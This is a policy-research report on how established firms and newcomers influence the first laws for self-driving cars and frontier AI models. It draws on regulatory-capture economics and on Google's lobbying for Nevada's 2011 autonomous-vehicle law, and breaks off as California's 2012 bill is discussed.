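# How incumbents and entrants shape early rules for transformative AI

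## What are early rules, and why does it matter who writes them?

Early rules are the first statute governing a new technology, the regulations an agency writes under it, and the definitions and numerical thresholds that later lawmakers copy. Companies often help to draft them, partly because they have a financial interest in the result and partly because few others understand the technology while it is new. This has happened twice in recent years in the United States, with self-driving vehicles and then with advanced AI models. In 2011 Nevada, after a campaign by Google, became the first state to authorise self-driving vehicles on public roads. By September 2017, according to Mobility Engineering's *Automated Driving*, 20 other states and Washington, D.C., had passed laws on them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) puts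 the total at 43 states by February 2026. California enacted the first state law on frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies can afford to train) in September 2025.

Which companies take part matters because they do not all want the same thing. A carmaker that has run factories for a century and a software firm that has none can both call for "safe testing" while wanting quite different clauses.

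### Why the first rules tend to last

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, has issued design standards since the late 1960s, many of them written for a human driver with a steering wheel and pedals. A robotaxi may not need either, but most of those in service have both because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, that is how their makers conform to the standards. A manufacturer that wants to leave them out can petition for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. By March 2026, NHTSA had granted one petition, for a small delivery vehicle made by Nuro, and was considering another from the robotaxi company Zoox.

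NHTSA has been slow to revise the standards themselves. Since 2018 it has taken up eleven rules on automated vehicles and finished one. In March 2026 it was still inviting comments on how the requirements for windshield wipers and defrosters should apply to cars without manual controls.

Early wording also lasts because other states copy it. The frontier AI law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it reserves some duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. American Legal Blogger describes the New York and California laws as similar, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of the Illinois text to those two. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions nearly identical across all three states, and reports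 that OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as a de facto national standard, under the name "reverse federalism". Whoever gets a number into the first statute may never have to argue for it again in later ones. Later states can still go further, as Illinois did by adding a yearly independent audit for the large developers, which neither of the earlier laws requires.

American states learn from and copy one another in many areas of law. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues describe this process in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, and say that states sometimes push their ideas up to the federal government. They add that a new firm can pick a place with favourable rules, build its business there, and then press other places to adopt matching rules.

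Complying with a rule can also give businesses a reason to defend it. Mermin (2009) observes in *Preemption*, a legal guide for public health workers, that some businesses have invested so much in adapting to differing state laws that they "see no reason to make things easier for their competitors".

Early rules can still be changed. The White House issued a sweeping order on AI in 2023, and the next administration rescinded it. NHTSA ordered companies in 2021 to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and had amended that order three times by 2025. Statutes are harder to change than orders like these, because changing them takes a legislative majority rather than an executive's signature.

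### Incumbents and entrants

An incumbent is a company already established in the market that a rule will govern. An entrant is a company trying to enter that market, or to create a new one where others are established. The same company can be an incumbent in one market and an entrant in another.

In 2011 Google was among the richest companies in the world, but it had never sold a car, so it was an entrant compared with General Motors or Honda. A decade later, *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* (Canis, 2021) still distinguished manufacturers of conventional vehicles from "developers" such as Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. A state that allowed only vehicle manufacturers to test self-driving cars would have kept Google out, at least until it found a carmaker to work with. NHTSA advised states against such limits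 in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), saying that no data linked experience in building cars with the ability to test the new technology safely.

Entrants can become incumbents. Waymo is now the established firm among robotaxi companies. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes Uber, which has its own self-driving ambitions, lobbying for laws that would require networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers, to keep Waymo from getting too far ahead.

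Frontier developers are in a similar position. OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (founded in 2021) are young companies that set out to compete with giants such as Google and Meta, which makes them entrants in that contest, but they are incumbents to a start-up of a dozen people. Google complicates the distinction because it is an older giant that also trains frontier models.

Legislators have begun to write laws that treat frontier developers differently from smaller ones. A California statute requires model developers of every size to post summaries of their training data. A draft federal bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would override that statute and concentrate reporting on frontier developers. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the bill would exempt open-source developers, start-ups and organisations with few resources, among others.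 Small firms would plainly gain from this, but it is less obvious whether large ones would object. Economists have competing theories, some of which predict regulatory capture, in which companies steer a rule or a regulator towards their own interest and away from the public's.

### Who regulates a car, and who regulates a model

Three levels of government regulate driving in the United States. The federal government, through NHTSA, regulates the vehicle. It sets design standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls, and manufacturers must certify that a car meets the standards before they sell it. States regulate the driver and most of what happens on the road. They issue licences, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and set the rules on insurance and liability. Cities manage the use of their streets, though state law often limits what they can do. NACTO's *Robotaxis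 Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transportation officials, warns that state or provincial law bars many cities from regulating robotaxis at all.

A driverless car does not fit this scheme. If a person runs a red light, the state fines the driver and perhaps takes away their licence, and NHTSA normally has no reason to get involved. When software is driving, the same mistake may also be a defect in the vehicle, which makes it a federal matter. Canis describes the roles of driver and vehicle as merging, and lists the future of the old division between state and federal authority among the issues that kept Congress from legislating.

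In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA relayed its parent department's strong request that states leave regulation of the design and performance of automated systems to the federal government alone. A New Jersey bill would nonetheless set a state rule on equipment. According to Axios, it would require self-driving vehicles to use cameras plus at least two additional sensors, which would in effect ban Tesla's camera-only service.

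A company that wanted to build a self-driving car in 2011 faced a federal agency that had been setting vehicle standards for more than forty years. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no federal agency had a comparable role for AI models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares registration requirements. Owners register cars with a motor vehicle department, manufacturers register medical devices and pesticides with federal agencies, and issuers register securities. AI model developers only have to register as ordinary businesses do, unless the model goes into a product that already has a regulator, such as a medical device.

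Hadfield offers several reasons why governments have found models hard to handle. The models are general-purpose, so a regulator responsible for one kind of product sees only part of what they do. Their makers cannot fully explain how they work, and the companies keep their methods secret. A researcher can buy a car and take it apart, but nobody outside the leading companies can rebuild one of their largest models and experiment on it. Most of what governments know is therefore what the companies have chosen to tell them. This affects who writes the rules, because a legislator who wants to define a dangerous model or pick a sensible threshold will probably have to ask the people who build such models.

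### Floors and ceilings

When two levels of government regulate the same thing, the higher level's law can displace the lower level's. Lawyers call this preemption. Federal law can preempt state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, which a federal statute or regulation states explicitly, from implied preemption, where Congress's intention to displace state law is implicit in the federal law's structure and purpose. States can preempt city laws in much the same way, and many cities have lost authority over robotaxis as a result.

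A federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets states go further. The Clean Water Act works like this: a state may not adopt a weaker pollution standard than the federal one, but it may adopt a stricter one. A federal *ceiling* forbids states to go further. Vehicle design has a ceiling. Once a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may have its own standard on that aspect only if the two are identical. (As Mermin points out, "ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, because such a law blocks weaker state rules as well as stricter ones.)

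The vehicle ceiling applies only where NHTSA has set a standard, and NHTSA has set none for how well an automated system must drive. It asked for comments on a framework for that in 2020 and was still analysing them in March 2026. This has left states room to write their own rules. If NHTSA ever finishes a federal standard, it could override some of those rules. Congress could also limit the states without waiting for a standard.

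The Trahan and Obernolte draft takes up the same choice for AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that for three years the draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of models. During that time it would act far more like a ceiling than a floor.

Mermin says that business groups tend to favour ceilings and public health advocates tend to favour floors, though he notes exceptions on both sides. Some health officials, for example, would rather argue their case once at the federal level than in all fifty states.

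### Transformative AI and the rules now in play

Transformative AI is AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody can measure a model's effect on society before people have used it, so legislators regulate something they can count as a stand-in, such as the number of computing operations used in training. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for models just beyond OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest then available. They chose that threshold because the government lacked knowledge about models beyond it, and they did not claim that models became dangerous at that point.

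Experts disagree about how much is at stake. Hadfield describes a split among the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warn that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun finds the idea ridiculous. If the warnings are even partly right, a badly written first rule could do serious harm. Hadfield doubts that ordinary legal methods will cope, because transformative AI would disrupt regulation itself and bring into the economy autonomous agents that the law does not yet recognise.

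The rules are still open to influence. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's starts in January 2027, according to KPMG. The Illinois law begins the same month. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks, meaning their plans for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. It also reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Congress has not yet passed its own frontier AI law. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to put guardrails in place quickly in the next Congress.

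The fifteen-year self-driving record is long enough to compare what companies asked for with what legislators gave them. It is harder to show that lawmakers acted because companies asked, since some rules would have passed anyway. A rule that suits a company may still be a good rule. NHTSA's advice against letting only carmakers test was convenient for Google, and it may well have been right. Effects on safety are even harder to assess, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure the safety of automated vehicles, and some of the evidence comes from Waymo, which uses it in lobbying. The questions are what incumbents and entrants each wanted from the first rules, how much of it they got, and whether anyone was safer as a result.

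## What does economic theory predict that incumbents and entrants will want?

Economists developed most of the theory of who wants regulation, and why, by studying older industries such as trucking, oil refining and banking. They assume that a company supports a rule if it expects to earn more with the rule than without it. This assumption is crude, but it leads to surprising predictions. An industry may ask for regulation, and a company may support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more.

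### Small groups with a lot at stake

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the starting point. Lobbying takes time and money, but members of a group benefit from a favourable law whether or not they helped pay for it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Nearly everybody in a large group does so, but in a small group where each member has a lot at stake, somebody usually finds it worth paying. As an invented example, suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households one dollar a year and earns each of five companies $20 million a year. The total gains equal the total losses, but each company can afford a lobbyist, while no household will spend an afternoon writing to a legislator to save a dollar.

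Drawing on Olson, Callander (2025) advises in *Regulating AI* that anyone predicting a political outcome should weigh the interest groups on each side and not rely too much on opinion polls. With a new technology, the least organised group is the companies that don't exist yet. A barrier to entry will hurt them most, and they can't lobby against it.

The Chicago economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulation. He took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers organises better than a mass of consumers (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works "primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify the article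 with the idea.

Stigler asked why American oil refiners had obtained import quotas rather than cash. The quotas raised the price of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year, but he reckoned the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. His answer was that a cash subsidy would attract new refiners seeking a share, whereas controls on entry or output keep the benefit with existing companies. He hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The federal board that regulated airlines, he noted, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

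The article's closest parallel to a fight over self-driving cars is its account of trucking. Railroads lost business to trucks in the 1920s and 1930s, mostly on short journeys, and responded in part by pressing for state regulation. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found that they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroad journeys were long (so trucks were less of a threat) and where the roads were good. These three variables explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Good roads are also a legitimate reason to allow heavy trucks, so the result shows that industry interests influenced the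 limits, but not that they were the only influence.

Economic theory predicts that incumbents will seek limits on who may test or sell a new technology that threatens their business. Michigan's 2016 law, which reserved some self-driving privileges for vehicle manufacturers, is an obvious case to check for this behavior.

Stigler also expected politics to give small companies more influence than the market does, a point that people who quote him tend to leave out. When the government first divided up the oil quotas, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. This is a reason to expect exemptions for start-ups even in laws that the largest companies helped to write.

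Stigler's conclusion went further than his evidence. He tested the theory on when states began licensing eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, and described the results as "not robust". A critique published in ProMarket fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that the evidence of political distortion is overwhelming, but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

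Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague, softened the theory in 1976. Politicians need votes from consumers as well as help from producers, so they seldom give either side everything. His version predicts a compromise that favours the industry, especially when the public is unlikely to notice the cost. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his recent restatement, which adds that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still damage competition. A large company can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than a small innovator can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. On this view, an AI rule that favours large developers may still be a good rule.

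### Why a company might welcome a cost

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a change that raises its own costs. If the change raises its rivals' costs by more, they produce less or charge more, and the market price goes up. The company gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. Unlike a price war, this does not require selling at a loss in the hope of recovering the money later, and it can be profitable even if every rival stays in business.

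Safety rules can easily have this effect because many of their costs are fixed. A company that must write a safety plan, run tests and hire an auditor will pay roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

In this hypothetical example, two companies sell similar AI services. Small has revenue of $50 million a year, Large has $5 billion, and each keeps 10% as profit. A new rule costs each company $5 million a year.

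The rule's $5 million cost is 10% of Small's revenue and all of its profit. Small will fight the rule, and may close if it loses. For Large, the same cost is 0.1% of revenue and 1% of profit.

Whether Large supports the rule depends on how much it would profit from weaker competition. If Small closes and all its customers move to Large, Large gains $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. That only covers the cost of complying, so the rule isn't worth lobbying for. But it may be if Large has ten such rivals. If they all close and Large picks up half of their combined $500 million in sales, it earns an extra $25 million in profit, and complying still costs $5 million. Weaker competition might also let Large raise its prices, and an increase of just 0.1% would cover the cost of complying if Large lost no customers.

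If the rule applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million (the figure that Illinois uses for some duties), Small pays nothing and stays open. It no longer opposes the rule and may even favour it slightly because it burdens Large, though a cost of 0.1% will hardly slow Large down. Large still pays $5 million but no longer gains customers from Small, so on these numbers it goes from a possible supporter to a mild opponent.

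Large might still support the rule for other reasons. It may already do everything the rule requires, so that the rule adds almost nothing to its costs and binds only less careful competitors. It may expect something worse, such as fifty different state laws, if this rule fails. Or it may want to raise the costs of a middle-sized rival, since a company with revenue of $600 million pays 0.8% of it, eight times Large's share. But Large cannot be using the rule to raise the costs of companies that are exempt from it. Exemptions are therefore useful evidence. A large company that supports a safety rule but resists an exemption for start-ups looks much more like Salop and Scheffman's company than one that asks for the exemption.

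Small should care how the threshold works. If its revenue grows past $500 million, it will owe the full $5 million at once, though that will be only 1% of its revenue. A threshold based on computing operations could apply to it sooner. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that today's frontier models will soon be surpassed, so a fixed threshold for models will eventually cover smaller companies that may not be able to comply. A small company should therefore want a high threshold that someone is required to update.

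### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that supports a rule because it will hurt competitors rarely tells legislators so. It needs a public reason, and often someone else has already given one. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) named this pattern after the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed legal competition for one day a week.

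In 1976, Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and were occasionally afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of them. From this experience, he concluded that industries want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully designed regulation can provide it while the public sees only the regulation's public purpose.

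Moral campaigners matter to profit-seekers because the most successful ventures of this kind need a real public concern. Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which draws on the author's time in several administrations, finds this alliance everywhere but reports that the winning moral arguments vary widely between administrations. We therefore expect a company's stated reasons to change with the government much more than its preferred clauses do.

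Almost any popular rule will make money for somebody, so finding a bootlegger proves little. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), himself called the original theory crude. A better test is to look for clauses on which the two allies ought to disagree. A Baptist would welcome a Sunday law that also paid for raids on illegal stills, and a bootlegger would not. With AI, a safety campaigner should want strict duties on the largest developers whether or not these affect competition. A developer that supports a law only for its effect on rivals should lose interest in any clause that falls mainly on itself. (Plenty of people at AI companies may have both motives, and may not know which one is doing the work.)

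Yandle's theory also predicts that such rules will be hard to remove, because the groups that fought for them will defend them. Reform tends to come when technology or prices change and the old protection is no longer profitable. For example, microwave and satellite links created opportunities that AT&T could not pursue as a regulated telephone monopoly, which made the monopoly less attractive to defend.

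### Companies that need the law to change

In Stigler's theory, entrants mostly suffer under rules that incumbents write. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), by Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, describes a more active kind of entrant, such as Uber or Airbnb, for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company may start operating where the law is unclear or even unfavourable, grow as fast as it can, and then ask its customers to defend it. By the time officials are ready to act, a ban would anger many voters. An app that can reach every user at once gets around Olson's problem by making a large, scattered group easy to organise.

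An entrant of this type should want a law that plainly permits its product, and should seek it where legislators are friendliest. It should also want a higher level of government to overrule a hostile lower one. Columbia Business School's *How New Industries Are Shaping Regulations* describes research by Yue and Wang on the drone industry and others, which found that new industries were more likely to commit to lobbying a state government that was ideologically distant from its local governments. Legislators in such states tend to regard local rules as extreme because of who wrote them. When Denton, Texas, banned fracking in 2014, state legislators quickly overturned the ban and complained about the town's "liberal, green-minded activists".

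The theory fits self-driving cars better than AI models. It may be unclear whether a driverless car is allowed on the road at all, so its maker has an immediate reason to seek legal permission. OpenAI needed no new law to release ChatGPT. For a frontier developer, the equivalent benefit would be protection from future laws.

### A race between learning and power

Callander argues that regulators who knew what harm a technology would do could write good rules before there was any industry to object. Regulators don't know this about AI. They can learn some of it from laboratory tests, but Callander thinks they can learn most of it, particularly the effects on society, only once people use the technology. Companies therefore have to build products and find customers before anyone can see the damage.

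The growth that brings this knowledge also gives the industry political power. Callander lists four things that an interest group needs: votes (from its own workers and those of its suppliers and customers), a message the public likes, money, and supporters in the right places for the electoral system. A growing industry tends to acquire all four, though not in strict proportion to its sales. The cryptocurrency industry used the huge market value of its largest companies to become the biggest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. So by the time the regulator learns what rule she needs, she may no longer be able to get it passed.

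Callander's argument implies that strict rules will become harder to enact as an industry grows, even as the evidence of harm improves. It doesn't rule out new laws, and California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws after the leading developers had become large companies. A proper test would compare those laws with what the same legislatures would have passed earlier, or with provisions they wanted but dropped.

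Beraja and Buera (2026) are less worried about governments waiting to act. In *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, which is about competition policy rather than safety, they find that a government can wait where companies compete mainly to win a whole market, as long as it commits to doing whatever is necessary if the industry becomes too concentrated. The race Callander describes is a reason to doubt that a government could keep that commitment.

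In Callander's account of rivalry within an industry, the first company in the market is also the first to hire lobbyists and get to know legislators. If a later company threatens to overtake it with a different technical approach, the first mover can lobby for standards that favor its own. Later entrants can anticipate this, so their safest course is to copy the established approach and try to do it better, which keeps anyone from using a standard to block them. The industry may end up committed to whatever approach happened to be tried first. Economists have other explanations for this kind of lock-in, such as the experience companies gain with a familiar method. Callander says that experience has some value, whereas lock-in through politics has none.

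The New Jersey sensor bill, which threatens Tesla's camera-only service, may be an example of this pressure to conform. But Tesla entered the robotaxi business after Waymo and did not copy its approach, so entrants can resist the pressure. Conformity can also be good for safety. If the first mover's method is the safer one, a standard built around it could protect the public as well as the first mover.

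### What companies know and don't say

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) focuses on lobbying through information, whereas most theories of lobbying concern money and votes. In its model, one incumbent dominates an existing market, and a regulator must either approve or forbid an innovation. If she approves it, the incumbent and some number of entrants would each sell their own version, and the best version would take the entire market. The companies know how good every version is, but the regulator knows only the probabilities. She suffers an extra loss if the winning version is bad enough to be harmful. The companies can advise her but cannot prove their claims.

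If only the incumbent has a version of the innovation, its advice is completely reliable. It will have the market either way, so it recommends the innovation only if the new product is better, which is also what the regulator wants.

Competition makes the incumbent's advice less useful to the regulator. The incumbent now recommends approval only if the new product is better and the incumbent would be the one selling it. It never recommends a harmful product, but it keeps quiet about good ones that would put it out of business. An entrant earns nothing under the present arrangement, so it has nothing to lose. It recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even if its product is dangerous. The regulator therefore learns from an entrant's advice who would win, but nothing about the product's quality.

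Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how quickly the incumbent's advice loses its value. Suppose each version has an even chance of beating the existing product, and the regulator says no unless a company gives her good reason to say yes. With *n* companies, the incumbent has the best version with probability 1/*n*, and the best version beats the existing product with probability 1 − (1/2)^*n*. The incumbent recommends approval only when both are true, so the chance of approval is:

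(1/*n*) × (1 − (1/2)^*n*)

More competition produces better products, but the regulator approves fewer of them. The result falls from 50% with one company to 37.5% with two, about 19% with five, and about 10% with ten. Over the same range, the chance that at least one company has a real improvement to offer rises from 50% to 99.9%.

A regulator who approves by default makes the opposite mistake of letting harmful innovations through. She refuses only when no company recommends approval, which happens when the incumbent would win with a product worse than its old one. If the innovation is harmful, the chance that the incumbent is the likely winner is again 1/*n*, so she stops half of the harmful innovations with two companies and a tenth with ten. Harmful winners become rarer as the number of companies grows, because the best of many versions is seldom bad. But this assumes that each version's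 quality is independent of the others, and Callander and Li acknowledge that the risk may remain if all the versions share the same uncertainty. Frontier models probably share it, since their developers use similar methods.

Callander and Li's historical example is FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, which dominated AM broadcasting, told the federal regulator that FM signals would interfere with AM and with early television. The regulator could not test this claim and restricted FM heavily, which delayed it for well over a decade. RCA did not need to bribe or befriend an official to get this result. In the model, a regulator who listens to the incumbent and even shields it from competition may be doing the best she can with what she knows, even though she will look captured from outside. A rule that suits an incumbent therefore does not by itself prove capture.

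The model's results depend heavily on how companies lobby. In another possible outcome, three or more companies all tell the truth and the regulator ignores any company that contradicts the others. Callander and Li set this outcome aside because it requires companies to lobby when they have nothing to gain. They also exclude technologies for which companies can provide hard evidence or run small trials. They include advanced AI among their examples because a mistake could be hard to reverse. But test results that outsiders can check are stronger evidence than a company's word, so the model should apply less as those tests improve.

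### Do technology companies really ask for barriers?

Ball doubts that the classic story describes this industry. He accepts that regulated companies often shape rules to suit themselves, but says that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors. He thinks the large ones have done well by exploiting existing rules, and cites Lina Khan's account of how Amazon grew by finding ways around antitrust law. He worries more about groups outside the industry, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, which may see AI as a threat. A powerful central regulator would give them a single place to lobby for slowing it down. They might, for example, ask for a rule that a licensed professional must review AI output that competes with professional work.

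Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks that large technology companies do seek protection, but in a less obvious way. They promote their own internal practices as the industry standard, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to meet it. His main example is California's 2018 consumer privacy law. According to Dickinson, industry lobbyists worked on the bill's definitions and exceptions rather than trying to block it. An official assessment later projected that small companies would bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs.

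Ball and Dickinson disagree less than they seem to. The privacy law began with a wealthy property developer, not Google or Facebook. He threatened to put a stricter measure to the voters, and legislators hurried to pass something first. This history is consistent with both Ball's claim that the industry did not ask for the law and Dickinson's claim that the industry shaped it. Both also have positions to defend. Ball proposes private oversight bodies in place of a central regulator, and Dickinson prefers general law, developed by courts, to statutes about particular technologies. Settling the disagreement would require counting how often technology companies have lobbied for barriers and how often against them, which neither does.

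That work has barely started for AI. In the *Introduction* to the volume that contains Callander's chapter, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues describe the available data as limited, and list how early decisions about rules affect later lobbying as an open question. Researchers can at least use the theories to decide what to look for. Many companies belong in more than one row of this table, and a company may change rows as it grows.

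| Type of company | What it should want from early rules | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent whose product the technology threatens | Limits on who may test or sell it; a regulator who says no by default | It supports open entry |
| Entrant opening a new market | Clear legal permission, first in a friendly state; state law that overrides hostile cities | It asks for strict licensing before it has a product |
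| First mover, once established | Standards that match its own methods; fixed costs with few exemptions | It asks for exemptions for smaller rivals |
| Later entrant with a different method | Rules about results instead of methods | It supports a standard that it cannot meet |
| Small company below a threshold | A high threshold that rises over time | It asks for the same duties as the largest companies |
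| Profession or industry that AI may replace | Compulsory human review; limits on use | It supports unrestricted use in its own field |

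## How did Google come to shape the first self-driving laws?

Google was testing self-driving cars on California roads before any American state had passed a law about them. By the start of 2011, the cars had covered more than 100,000 miles with a safety driver behind the wheel. The Eno Center for Transportation's *The Wild West Era of Autonomous Vehicles is Over* (2017) quotes an interview in which Anthony Levandowski, one of the project's leaders, recalled that if people asked what was on the cars, "we'd say it's a laser and just drive off".

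Google's team believed the cars were almost certainly illegal. It also feared that if legislators first took an interest after a bad crash, they might set the technology back by years. According to the Associated Press article *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (2014), Google then asked for regulation, which businesses rarely do.

### Nevada passes a law

In January 2011, Levandowski met David Goldwater, a lobbyist and former Nevada legislator, at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. Google hired Goldwater after he advised it to avoid California's bruising politics for the moment and start in Nevada, where the legislature prefers light regulation.

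By 22 February Goldwater was testifying before a state senate committee. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2011) record his claim that Google's seven test cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with only occasional human control. He added that the governor's office and the director of the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already supported the project. The committee was considering a ban on using phones while driving, which Goldwater supported, but he asked for an exemption for self-driving cars.

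The main bill, AB 511, reached an Assembly committee on 7 April, and nobody spoke against it. Goldwater asked members to imagine a car that drops its owner at the door and then finds a parking space. He said that Google wanted no grants or special tax breaks, and that a state that passed its law before the technology arrived would attract engineering and manufacturing. When a member asked whether anyone had committed to developing the cars in Nevada, he replied that in a global economy it was hard to commit to being anywhere.

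General Motors had a lobbyist in the room. AB 511 combined two unrelated proposals, and he presented the other one, on parking for electric cars. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) show no comment from him on Google's half. (Goldwater had other clients too. Earlier that afternoon he had spoken for two taxi companies against a licensing exemption for a non-profit service that drives elderly people, so he defended incumbents and an entrant at the same sitting.)

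The state senate passed the bill by 20 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2011), and it became law in June, five months after the conversation in Las Vegas. The Associated Press credits test rides that impressed the governor and other policymakers, and a process that moved too fast for carmakers to influence. Both explanations need some qualification. The governor's ride described in the Las Vegas Review-Journal took place in July, too late to have won his signature, and at least one large carmaker had ample opportunity to read the bill. Carmakers may not yet have cared much about a company with seven cars.

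### Google helps to write the rules

The statute was short. It defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive without a person's active intervention. It left the DMV to set rules on matters including insurance, testing, minimum safety standards and the areas where companies could test, according to Justia's *2013 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2013).

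DMV staff had a few months to write these rules for a technology they didn't know, and at first they panicked. Their director, Bruce Breslow, had loved the idea of driverless cars since he saw an exhibit at the 1964 World's Fair. He shelved other projects and moved money around so he wouldn't have to ask for the $200,000 the work required. Google sent David Estrada, the legal director of its research division, from San Francisco to the drafting meetings in Carson City. Breslow later credited Estrada with suggestions that made the rules much shorter and less burdensome.

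Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in self-driving car law then at Stanford, described one session at which carmakers' representatives made suggestions and Google, not the DMV, responded. "It wasn't always clear who was leading," he told the Associated Press.

The rules took effect on 1 March 2012. Under the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), a company that wanted to test on public roads had to:

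- prove that its cars had already driven 10,000 miles in autonomous mode, in varied conditions;
- demonstrate the technology to the DMV and get approval for each area where it planned to test;
- post a bond of $1 million for up to five cars, $2 million for six to ten, or $3 million for more;
- keep two trained people in the car, one of them able to take complete control, unless the DMV agreed otherwise;
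- fit a separate recorder to save sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision;
- report crashes and traffic citations within ten business days.

Google could meet these terms easily. By Goldwater's figures, it had driven fourteen times the required distance before AB 511 had a hearing. A start-up would have had to drive its 10,000 miles somewhere else first, and then find $1 million. Levandowski later left Google to found a self-driving truck company called Otto, which in 2016 filmed a truck on a Nevada highway without the required test licence, over the DMV's objections.

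There is little sign that Google wanted this apparent barrier to entry. Breslow remembered the company arguing for lighter rules. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' October 2011 draft, *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles*, would have required a flat $1 million bond, so the terms for large fleets became harsher while Google was taking part.

Nevada's clause on empty self-driving cars had the greatest long-term value to Google. The state's rules held whoever engaged the system responsible as the driver, even if that person was not in the car. Once these cars went on sale, an owner could send one out empty if its certificate of compliance allowed it, and the manufacturer could issue that certificate itself.

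Carmakers took part in the rulemaking. Their two trade associations sent written comments, as did Google, a parts supplier, several insurers and one private citizen. Some carmakers asked for an exemption for any vehicle that met federal safety standards, but the DMV refused because no federal standard covered autonomous driving. Some companies wanted the rules to include detailed test procedures like those carmakers already used, a request close to what economic theory predicts of established firms. The DMV replied that it lacked the expertise to write them. Carmakers also wanted protection from liability when another company fitted self-driving equipment to one of their cars, but the DMV left that question to the courts.

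They did get wording that kept adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping and similar aids outside the rules, so their existing products were unaffected. Police and insurers got the crash recorder they had requested, although some carmakers objected.

### California follows

Google's real target was California, its home state. Smith told the Las Vegas Sun that the Nevada law was in some ways a stepping stone. In January 2012 Google met Alex Padilla, a state senator with an engineering degree from MIT, who agreed to sponsor a bill. Padilla said that Nevada's law helped him convince colleagues that they needed to act, since California did not want a flagship company to move jobs to Nevada. In March he arrived at the news conference for his bill, SB 1298, in the driver's seat of a Google car.

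Hardly any legislators voted against California's self-driving car bill. The California Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2012) records a 37–0 first Senate vote and no opposing votes in two Assembly committees. The arguments were over amendments, especially on liability and on cars with no human inside.

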